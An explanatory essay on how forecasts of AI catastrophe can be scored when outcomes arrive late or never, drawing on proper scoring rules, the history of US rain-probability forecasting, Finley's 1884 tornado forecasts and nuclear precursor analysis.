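# Verification feedback for AI risk forecasts that resolve slowly or never

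## Why forecasts of AI catastrophe get almost no feedback

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened. It developed in meteorology, where Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it had already been controversial for more than half a century. Economists and psychologists have since adopted many of its tools. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists under the World Meteorological Organization, gives three main reasons for verifying forecasts: to monitor how good they are, to find out what forecasters are doing wrong, and to compare forecasting systems.

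An AI risk forecast is a stated probability that AI will cause a given large harm by a given date, such as human extinction by 2100. Forecasters disagree by factors of a hundred or more, and governments have to decide whose numbers, if anyone's, to act on. People usually settle such disputes by verification, which means checking forecasts against outcomes. Very little verification is possible for AI catastrophe, because the outcomes come late or never and a single outcome carries little information.

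### How forecasters keep score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Meteorologists also call this reliability. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half of the times when the forecast was 80% or higher, so those forecasts were too confident. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

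The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones together. For a forecast probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is (p − y)². A forecast of 70% followed by rain gives (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The same forecast followed by a dry day gives 0.49. Averaged over many forecasts, lower is better. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and the rainy day scores 0.18.)

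Brier chose the square for a reason. Weather forecasters had learned to "play the system", because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than working out the weather. Under the Brier score that effort is wasted. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and the only part the forecaster controls, (p − q)², is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21; someone who believes 70% and says 100% expects 0.30. A rule with this property, under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting their true probability, is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review a whole family of them. The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm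 of the probability given to whatever happened. It is infinite for anyone who gave zero probability to an event that then occurs. The choice of rule matters, because two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

A score also has to be compared with that of a baseline forecast. Meteorologists use the long-run frequency, for example, or "no change from today". Brier's example had ten forecasts and three rainy days. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Skill is usually measured as one minus the ratio of the forecasts' score to the baseline's, which here is about 0.55. A skill of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 1 means perfect.

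Brier scores for rare events need to be compared with a baseline. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always says "0%" gets an average Brier score of 0.01, which is near-perfect but reflects no skill. AI extinction is the extreme case because it has never happened. Its historical frequency is zero, and as long as humanity survives, no forecaster can score better than one who always says "0%".

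### What useful feedback requires

In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools of research on intuition, asked when an expert's judgement deserves trust. They agreed that the answer depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities, and that the expert's own confidence is a poor guide.

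To learn from making probability forecasts, a forecaster needs clearly defined events, quick outcomes, many similar cases, and a score reported back to them. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) found that reporting the score made the difference. Subjects made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Telling them only what had happened had very little effect, but showing them their own calibration improved it, in one step between the second and third sessions.

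People can learn calibration quickly from feedback. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people complete 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round, so a couple of hundred scored judgements may be enough to train someone. However, the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. This is a reason to doubt that training forecasters on short-term questions would make their forecasts of AI extinction reliable, though the laboratory tasks were far simpler than either kind of forecasting.

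An AI extinction forecast does best on clarity. Whether humans still exist in 2100 is a very clear question, although "because of AI" could be hard to establish after, for example, a war fought with AI-designed weapons. Broader terms such as "existential catastrophe" leave more room for argument. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) ran into similar vagueness when looking for past forecasts of ten years or more to check. Many were too imprecise to judge, and the facts needed to check some of the precise ones were hard to find.

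Speed is plainly missing: a forecaster who is thirty in 2026 would be over a hundred when the question closed.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe also lack similar past cases to learn from, which is the central objection in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can look up thousands of comparable drivers. For AI extinction, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroids. No asteroid has wiped out humanity either, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics links the size of an impact to its frequency and damage. Astronomers can therefore extrapolate from small impacts to a large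 one, whereas no comparable law connects small AI accidents to large ones.

### Slow questions, unanswerable questions and questions with no survivors

Some questions just take a long time to resolve. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, set out a plan to compare people's accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050 as the decades pass. Those questions will eventually be answered, but perhaps too late to be useful.

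Other questions never resolve. "How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2050 if governments ban the largest training runs in 2027?" has no answer if governments don't impose the ban. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) aims to handle what it calls "otherwise unanswerable questions", and the blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that its method is meant for conditional and counterfactual questions as well as distant ones. Policy depends heavily on such questions, since a government choosing between two courses sees only the result of the one it takes.

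A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, because otherwise no one is left to score it. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of p can therefore only receive a Brier score of (p − 0)², or p². Lower Brier scores are better, so forecasters score best by reporting zero, whatever they believe. A prize payable in 2101 for the best extinction forecast would reward understating the risk.

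Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite incentive. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes giving too little probability to a rare event that then happens, but barely penalizes giving too much, so a forecaster who is unsure has reason to choose the high end of the range. This incentive applies to disasters with survivors but not to extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecast. Forecasters may still choose high numbers for extinction out of habit from questions that do get scored.

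### How much an uneventful century would prove

Suppose all these obstacles vanished and outcomes came in promptly. How many would it take to show that a forecast was too high?

If an event has a 5% chance of happening in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is 0.95ⁿ. That chance is 5.1% after 58 cases and 4.8% after 59. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis if a result at least as extreme as the one observed would have less than a 5% chance under it, so rejecting a rate of 5% takes 59 cases without an event, and rejecting lower rates takes many more.

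| Claimed chance per case | Event-free cases needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.12% | 2,495 |

Feedback on forecasts requires independent cases, but questions about AI are rarely independent, and forecasters can observe only one course of events this century. Fifty questions that all depend on whether models keep improving at the present pace are closer to one case than to fifty.

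In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of a worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median member of a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Those forecasts imply probabilities of 0.80 and 0.9988 that no such catastrophe happens by then. If none does, the evidence will favour the sceptics by 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1. An observer who started out trusting both groups equally would end up at roughly 56 to 44 in favour of the sceptics, a shift of six percentage points after three-quarters of a century.

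A catastrophe would be far more informative than its absence, favouring the worried group by 0.20/0.0012, or about 167 to 1, though there might be no survivors to use that evidence. But even the worried group thinks the uninformative outcome, no catastrophe, is four times as likely. Resolving the question people care about most would therefore probably leave the disagreement almost unchanged.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record on other questions could not expose a forecaster who habitually overstates small risks. They call this sort of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable" and illustrate it with two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. Those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports them exactly, while the other reports anything below 1% as 1%, so that a one-in-a-million risk becomes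 one in a hundred. They calculate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for one to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would score better.

That conclusion is too strong. The numbers behind it come from giving the two forecasters different sets of events, so chance differences between the sets hide the difference in average Brier score, which is less than one in a million. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and roughly a hundred thousand questions are enough under either rule. The forecasters disagree only about events with a true chance below 1%, so a test of only such events would need about a thousand. This is an old lesson in meteorology, where the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that pooling unlike cases can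 hide differences in performance and recommends splitting them into similar groups that are still large enough to give reliable results.

A tournament with a thousand resolved questions about rare events would be very large but conceivable. It could reveal that a forecaster overestimates small risks in general, but not that the same forecaster overestimates the risk of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds on that narrower point.

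### Testing a forecaster, a method or a forecast

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Questions that are indisputably relevant take decades to resolve, and it is debatable whether those that resolve quickly and cleanly are relevant. Karger and colleagues propose asking a mixture of the two, so that each kind offsets the other's weaknesses. Assessing any substitute for the missing outcomes requires knowing what is used in their place and whether a good result is evidence about the forecaster, the method or the forecast itself.

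Forecasters can be scored on questions that have resolved, but using those scores to judge their forecasts on unresolved questions assumes that their skill carries over. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's election record should do little to persuade anyone. They accept that success in predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill in predicting further milestones, but it remains an open question how far that skill extends to forecasting catastrophe.

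A forecasting method is a procedure that different people could follow, such as continuing a trend line or taking the median of a group's forecasts. Researchers can test a method on hundreds of past cases, using only what was known before each one, and count its errors without waiting for new outcomes. Such a backtest is evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophe only if the method would work for them too. A trend line that predicted computer speeds for forty years may be little help in predicting how systems nobody has built will behave.

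A forecast can be checked against the outcome, against earlier events that ought to raise or lower the probability, or against the forecaster's other forecasts. The last check can reveal a contradiction without waiting for the outcome. Someone who gives a 5% chance to AI killing everyone by 2100 and a 3% chance to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by then has made a mistake, because if AI kills everyone, it also kills at least a tenth. Passing this check proves much less than failing it, since two forecasters who put the same risk at 20% and 0.12% can both be consistent even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

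## Rain forecasts in the United States: verification when outcomes arrive daily

American rain forecasters have quick outcomes and similar cases to learn from, which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack. They have also kept records for decades, so rain forecasting is a good field for studying how feedback helps forecasters and which parts of it matter.

### How rain forecasts became probabilities

Forecasters used to express doubt about rain in words, such as "a slight chance of rain today", or not at all. The Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing numerical probabilities in 1955. The federal Weather Bureau followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, according to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy's *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975). *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* (1965) documents a trial in Philadelphia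 in which duty forecasters assigned rain probabilities four times a day from February 1963 to January 1965.

In June 1965 George Cressman, the Weather Bureau's director of National Meteorological Services, wrote to the regional offices that no one knew how accurate forecasts could be with the science of the day. He said the Bureau should meanwhile at least tell the public how uncertain its forecasts were, and he thought probabilities were the most practical way to do it. The nationwide programme of probability forecasts began that year. The Bureau became the National Weather Service in 1970.

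Forecasters in the western states first practised in private, as Diemer (1966) described in *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs*. From October 1965 to March 1966, 26 local stations forecast the probability of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation in the official rain gauge during a stated period, usually 12 hours. Four times a day, most stations issued probabilities for five periods covering the next three days, choosing from 13 permitted values between 0 and 100%. A station on this schedule produced 20 probabilities a day, or about 3,600 in six months, though many covered the same hours.

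Forecasters entered the rainfall on the same sheet and squared their own errors. A forecaster who had given a 2% chance of rain before a wet afternoon recorded a squared error of 0.9604. The regional office in Salt Lake City then compared each station's Brier score with the scores of two baseline forecasts. One was the long-run frequency of rain at that station, and the other was the guidance, a set of probabilities that a regional forecast centre had sent the station beforehand. Stations received their results every month. For the first 36 hours ahead, the local forecasts scored on average 21% better than the long-run frequency, and the guidance scored 14% better. Between 36 and 72 hours ahead, those figures fell to 6% and 3%. Diemer concluded that nearly all the stations had become proficient.

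The early results also changed the instructions. By December the regional office had noticed that forecasters gave high probabilities, such as 70% and 80%, more often than the rain justified. It told this to another 16 stations that joined in January 1966. It also reminded stations in dry areas that where the long-run frequency is 4%, a forecast of 20% is already five times the normal chance. The new stations had to plot their own calibration at the end of every month.

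People have disagreed even about which event a rain forecast describes. The American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* lists four ways to read a 30% chance of rain in Boston: rain over 30% of the city, rain for 30% of the time, a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the city, or a 30% chance at any given spot. Only the last is correct. Winkler and Murphy report that in a survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, only 40.1% preferred that definition, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, put similar questions to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39% knew that the forecast was for a single point, though 90% correctly interpreted an 80% chance of precipitation or its equivalent, a 20%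 chance of none. People who agree on what "20%" means may therefore still be picturing different events. Rain forecasts could be scored against a rain gauge despite this confusion, but questions about AI seldom have a comparable measurement.

### Reading a reliability diagram

The monthly plots were reliability diagrams. To draw one, a forecaster groups past forecasts by stated probability and calculates how often it rained in each group. The stated probability goes on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means it rained less often than the forecaster said, and a point above means it rained more often.

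Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts, using only two probabilities:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The 20% forecasts lie on the diagonal and the 80% forecasts lie below it. The forecaster looks overconfident about rainy days, but 50 forecasts are too few to be sure. Someone whose 80% forecasts were calibrated would still see 35 or fewer rainy days in 50 about 6% of the time.

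A diagram that combines forecasts for different places can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Experiences with a Probabilistic Forecasting Game for Meteorology Students*, Decker analysed 6,688 rain forecasts by students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Taken together, the forecasts were mostly too low. When students said 30%, for example, it rained 47% of the time. But they badly overestimated the chance of rain in their own town, New Brunswick, where it rained after only 12% of their 50% forecasts. They underestimated it in the only other place they forecast for, which the instructor had picked because it was hard to forecast. A student who raised all their forecasts to correct for the combined diagram would have made the New Brunswick ones worse.

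### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. For each probability f that a forecaster uses, let n be the number of such forecasts and o the share of them followed by rain. Let N be the total number of forecasts and ō the overall share of rainy days. Then

Brier score = Σ n(f − o)²/N − Σ n(o − ō)²/N + ō(1 − ō).

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram, so lower is better. In the example, only the 80% forecasts are off the diagonal, by 0.1, and they make up half of all forecasts, so the reliability term is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005.

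The resolution component measures how well the forecaster separated wet days from dry ones. It rained on 45% of the 100 days. The observed frequencies of 20% and 70% each differ from that average by 25 percentage points, so the resolution component is 0.25² = 0.0625. The formula subtracts this component, so a higher value improves the score.

The uncertainty, 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, depends only on the weather. It is greatest where rain falls half the time and close to zero in a desert. The whole sum is

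0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19.

Forecasting 45% every day would be perfectly calibrated but have zero resolution, and would score 0.2475. The forecaster's skill against that baseline is 1 − 0.19/0.2475, or 23%. Replacing every 80% with 70% would remove the calibration error but improve the score only from 0.19 to 0.185. Most of this forecaster's skill comes from knowing which days are more likely to be wet.

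The same is true of real forecasts. In Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, the resolution term for the National Weather Service's forecasts was roughly ten times the reliability term. Resolution shrank as forecasters looked further ahead, while reliability hardly changed.

Forecasting further ahead makes it harder to tell wet days from dry ones, but the forecasts can stay calibrated. A forecaster who has no idea what the weather will do in nine days can say "21%" if that is how often it rains there, and it will rain on about 21% of the days given that forecast. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no long-run frequency to fall back on, so looking further ahead can also make their calibration worse.

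### How well forecasters did on rain and temperature

After a decade of the national programme, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. The Weather Service rain forecasts in their sample had an overall skill score of about 31% relative to always forecasting the long-run frequency of rain.

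The temperature results are more surprising, because the public temperature forecasts did not include probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, report a test with four experienced forecasters in Denver between August 1972 and March 1973. Each forecaster first named a temperature that they thought the day's high or low was equally likely to fall above or below. Two then gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true temperature, and a wider one with a 75% chance. The other two had to use ranges of 5°F and 9°F centred on their first answer, and estimated the probability that the temperature would fall inside each.

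| Range | Average stated probability | How often the temperature fell inside |
|---|---|---|
| Width chosen for a 50% chance | 50% | 45% |
| Width chosen for a 75% chance | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed at 5°F | 60% | 46% |
| Fixed at 9°F | 80% | 66% |

The forecasters who chose the width were almost perfectly calibrated, and with 132 forecasts their small shortfalls could easily be due to chance. Those who worked with fixed widths were clearly overconfident. Perhaps it is easier to adjust a range than a probability, but with two people in each group, the difference could also be due to the individual forecasters.

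Murphy and Winkler note that even the overconfident pair did better than the subjects of many laboratory experiments, and credit the forecasters' knowledge of meteorology. Their forecasting experience may also have helped. Seven years of giving rain probabilities may have taught them to handle uncertainty in general. They had also seen thousands of their temperature forecasts miss by a few degrees, so they knew roughly how large their errors were, even though nobody had scored them on probabilities.

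### The Weather Channel and the Weather Service

The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, forecasts the same rain as the Weather Service for a mass audience. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) draws on 169,163 of its forecasts, collected for 42 places across the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. Skill in the table is relative to the average frequency of rain.

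| Days ahead | Average forecast | Observed frequency of rain | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% | 36% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% | 32% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 5% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8% |

The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its low forecasts were much too high. It gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and rain fell on 5.5% of those occasions. With that many forecasts, the observed frequency would almost certainly have fallen between 18.5% and 21.5% if 20% had been right.

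Eight or nine days ahead, a Weather Channel viewer would have done better to ignore the forecast and assume the average chance of rain. The forecast probabilities were far too extreme. Whatever probability the channel gave nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time. Of the 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60% chance of rain and only 95 gave a 50% chance.

Bickel and Kim trace the exaggerated risk of rain in The Weather Channel's low forecasts to how the percentages were produced. Staff did not set them directly. They changed a description such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the numbers to match. The software counted anything below 30% as dry, and seems to have treated all such probabilities as much the same. A broadcaster might also prefer to overstate the chance of rain because viewers mind unexpected rain more than an unexpectedly dry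 day, but Bickel and Kim's explanation does not depend on that commercial motive.

The missing 50% forecasts, however, do come from an incentive. Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided 50% because it believed viewers would take that number as an admission of ignorance. Where it rains on about a fifth of days, a 50% forecast is a strong warning. The policy made the company look more knowledgeable but worsened its forecasts' scores.

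Bickel and colleagues later compared the Weather Channel with the Weather Service and a smaller company, CustomWeather, on nearly 13 million forecasts made between November 2008 and October 2010. The Weather Service and the Weather Channel both forecast 12-hour periods, and the Weather Service did better. In the cooler half of the year, its skill was 47%, 41% and 33% at one, two and three days ahead, compared with 42%, 37% and 27% for the Weather Channel. Differences in timing gave the Weather Service an advantage in the West, but it also did better in the Northeast, where both forecast the same hours with the same lead time.

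By then the Weather Channel was underestimating the chance of rain three to seven days ahead. That does not fit well with a general fear of complaints from people caught in unexpected rain, which should raise the forecast chance at every lead time.

The Weather Service's forecasts were also biased. In the warmer months, its three-day forecasts gave an average chance of rain of 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap arose because its website showed no probability when the chance was zero and usually none when it was 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero. But many of its mid-range forecasts were also about five percentage points too low. After more than forty years of daily outcomes, the Service's calibration was good but still imperfect.

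### Did feedback cause the calibration?

The history of rain forecasting doesn't by itself prove that feedback makes forecasters well calibrated, though rain forecasters are the standard example of this effect. In the western test of 1965–66, the regional office sent results to all participating stations, so there was no comparison group that didn't receive them.

In *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, Murphy and the Dutch meteorologist Harald Daan came closer to a test by comparing forecasters' first and second years at Zierikzee, in the Netherlands. They found calibration feedback effective, but the forecasters also had another year's practice by then, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The laboratory experiment by Benson and Önkal separated them better, because subjects who learned only the outcomes got as much practice and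 barely improved.

An experiment in St. Louis provides suggestive evidence, though Winkler and Murphy did not set out to collect it. From November 1972 to March 1973, 14 forecasters gave the usual probability of rain at a point and the probability of rain at one or more of 20 gauges across the metropolitan area. Their probabilities for single points were reliable, but their probabilities for the area were considerably too low. Rain somewhere in a city is generally more likely than rain at one spot in it, yet in 89% of cases the forecasters' probability for the area equaled their highest probability for any single point.

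The same people made both kinds of forecast, with the same knowledge of the weather and the same guidance. They had spent years making and checking forecasts for a single gauge, but had no such practice with forecasts for the whole area. This difference in feedback could explain the difference in calibration, but so could confusion about an unfamiliar definition, although the forecasters had it in writing. Either way, good calibration on one question did not carry over to a closely related one. This gives a reason from outside the laboratory to doubt whether skill on short-term AI questions carries over to questions about extinction.

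Daily outcomes were not enough by themselves, because feedback can only help if someone is willing and able to act on it. The Weather Channel could check its eight-day forecasts every day, just like its forecasts for tomorrow. Bickel and Kim published the faults of the eight-day forecasts in December 2008, but over the two years to October 2010 those forecasts still had negative skill, and 60% was still the most common forecast. By contrast, when Bickel and colleagues pointed out that CustomWeather's forecasts for seven or more days ahead clustered on certain probabilities and omitted others altogether, the company's founder traced the problem to the way it turned rainfall totals into probabilities and agreed that the method needed improvement.

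Computer guidance can't explain the early results, though it is otherwise a serious rival explanation, because a forecaster who copies a well-calibrated model will be well calibrated too. In 1965 the guidance came from other forecasters, who relied mainly on judgement. Stations improved their forecasts after receiving it, but the local forecasts still beat it. Two research centres had done earlier work on statistical prediction, but Glahn (2013), a veteran of the Weather Service, writes that none of the specific results of that work had entered mainstream forecasting.

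In the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler directly tested how computer guidance affected rain forecasts. Fifteen forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle wrote down a rain probability after looking at everything except the Weather Service's new statistical guidance. They then read the guidance and could revise their forecast. On average they moved about 20% of the way towards it, and their scores barely changed. The guidance alone scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle. The forecasters were evidently not copying the guidance, though the test probably understates its influence because they saw it last.

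Meteorologists can now correct a model's probabilities by rerunning it on past weather, so recent calibration is weaker evidence about human learning than the results of the 1960s and 1970s.

Repetition is harder to separate from feedback, since forecasters learn little from feedback unless similar cases recur. In 1965, a western station made more forecasts in two weeks than each subject in Benson and Önkal's experiment made in total. Decker's students, who forecast only once or twice a week, had clear outcomes and regular scores but remained poorly calibrated. Decker leaves open whether showing them their reliability diagrams during the term would help. Unlike tornadoes, rain is also frequent enough for errors to show up quickly.

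Formal training in probability probably contributed little to the forecasters' reliability, because they had little of it. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports a 1972 survey of Weather Service forecasters, which covered subjects including the feedback they received and its effect on their forecasts. Forecasters returned 689 of the 1,015 questionnaires. Seven years into the programme, the replies still showed enough confusion that Murphy and Winkler recommended training in probability and statistics. The forecasters' training in meteorology, however, must have helped them tell wet days from dry ones, and may have helped their calibration too.

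About half of the forecasters in the survey also said that their impression of how the public understood the forecasts affected the numbers they gave. Some moved closer to a plain yes or no, and others closer to the long-run frequency. No scoring rule removes this pressure, because even a proper one makes honest reporting the best choice only for forecasters who care mainly about their score.

Feedback probably improved the forecasters' calibration, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement was due to feedback. The forecasters also had expertise, constant repetition and a known long-run frequency of rain. AI risk forecasters may have plenty of expertise, but on the ultimate question they have neither repetition nor a known long-run frequency.

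### Practices to look for in other fields

The rain programme suggests seven practices to look for when other fields, or AI forecasters, claim to have a substitute for it:

1. Define the event in advance, including who or what will decide whether it happened.
2. Record every forecast as a number, and don't leave blanks for someone else to interpret.
3. Get outcomes back quickly enough for the same forecasters to use them.
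4. Collect many similar cases, and check separately those that differ in place, season or distance.
5. Use a proper scoring rule, and compare the score with a simple baseline forecast.
6. Show forecasters how often events happened at each probability they gave, as well as their overall score.
7. Give someone the job of changing the forecasts, or the method behind them, when the results are bad.

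## Tornado forecasts and nuclear near misses: verification when the event is rare

Tornadoes and reactor accidents are much rarer than rain. Meteorologists responded by changing how they scored forecasts, and nuclear engineers began to study near misses as well as accidents.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Each forecast called conditions in a district either favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combined the results:

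| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct, which comes to 96.6% (2,708 of 2,803). Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2% (2,752 of 2,803).

Gilbert proposed ignoring the 2,680 cases in which Finley forecast no tornado and none appeared. The score is then hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Finley gets 28/123, or 23%, and someone who never forecasts a tornado gets zero. Later meteorologists reinvented this score at least twice, as the "threat score" and the "critical success index".

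Gilbert also allowed for lucky hits. Tornadoes appeared in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so 100 warnings issued at random would have hit about 1.8 of them. Subtracting 1.8 from both the top and bottom of the fraction lowers Finley's score slightly, to 22%.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the share of tornado-free cases with a false alarm, 72/2,752, from the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 28/51, which gives 0.52. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from an Australian weather research centre, points out that Peirce's score stays close to the share of events caught when events are rare. False alarms therefore lower it very little. A forecaster who caught all 51 tornadoes but raised 550 false alarms would easily beat Finley on Peirce's score, with 0.80, but would get only 8% on Gilbert's first one.

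Either ranking can be right, depending on how much harm a missed tornado does compared with a false alarm. Murphy quotes a writer named Nichols, who argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast might still be high enough to justify a tornado warning.

Much of the trouble came from limiting the forecasts to yes or no. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings but only 0.9% of his other forecasts, so the warnings were informative. But if yes and no are scored as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his forecasts get a Brier score of 0.034, almost twice as bad as the 0.018 for always forecasting the average frequency of 1.8%. If Finley had said 28% and 0.9% instead, the score would have been 0.015, a skill of 14%. He couldn't have known those exact percentages in advance, but even rough ones would have scored better than yes or no.

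The tornado count was also incomplete. Finley had more than 800 reporting stations but considered them too few to cover the districts. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### The forecaster's dilemma

All these scores include the false alarms, but the public tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis and afterwards gained a reputation for superior foresight. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which had struck without a warning and killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists three years later.

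If forecasters receive a Brier score only when the disaster happens, that score is (1 − p)², and they do best by always saying 100%. Extinction forecasts create the opposite incentive, to say 0%.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a signal that forecasters can see and random noise that they can't. An ideal forecaster reports the signal. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it, which is far too much. The table gives the average squared error for both, and for a forecaster who always predicts the long-run average.

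| Forecaster | All cases | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does ten times worse than the ideal forecaster over all cases, but better on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes were large partly because of unforeseeable noise, so an honest forecast usually looks too low afterwards.

The same thing happens in less dramatic settings. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether its sales forecast was good. If the shop checks only days when it sells out, even well-calibrated forecasts will seem too low. A forecaster who expects such a review has reason to forecast too high, because nobody checks the forecasts for ordinary days.

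The remedy is to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome, as a reliability diagram does. For Finley, that means counting how many of his 100 tornado warnings came true, which was 28. Some proper scoring rules give extra weight to extreme outcomes, but they also have to score the cases where nothing extreme happened.

After an AI disaster, people who had predicted one would look prescient, even if they had also predicted several that never came. Judging them fairly would require a record of all their warnings, compiled before anyone knew which would come true.

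### From fault trees to near misses

Nuclear engineers needed to estimate the frequency of reactor meltdowns long before enough had happened to count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 therefore calculated it from smaller failures, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken valves, stuck pumps and human errors that could cause it. Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path, then added the results for all paths that ended in a melted core. The total was about 5 meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

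The method requires failure rates, but in the early 1970s nuclear plants had produced few records. An official later recalled at a public briefing that the analysts had based their failure rates for pipes on oil refineries (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"*, transcript, 1982).

In 1978 a review group recommended applying the same kind of analysis to actual malfunctions. The Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania severely damaged a reactor core. A precursor is an event that forms part of a possible path to core damage, such as a backup pump failing when it isn't needed.

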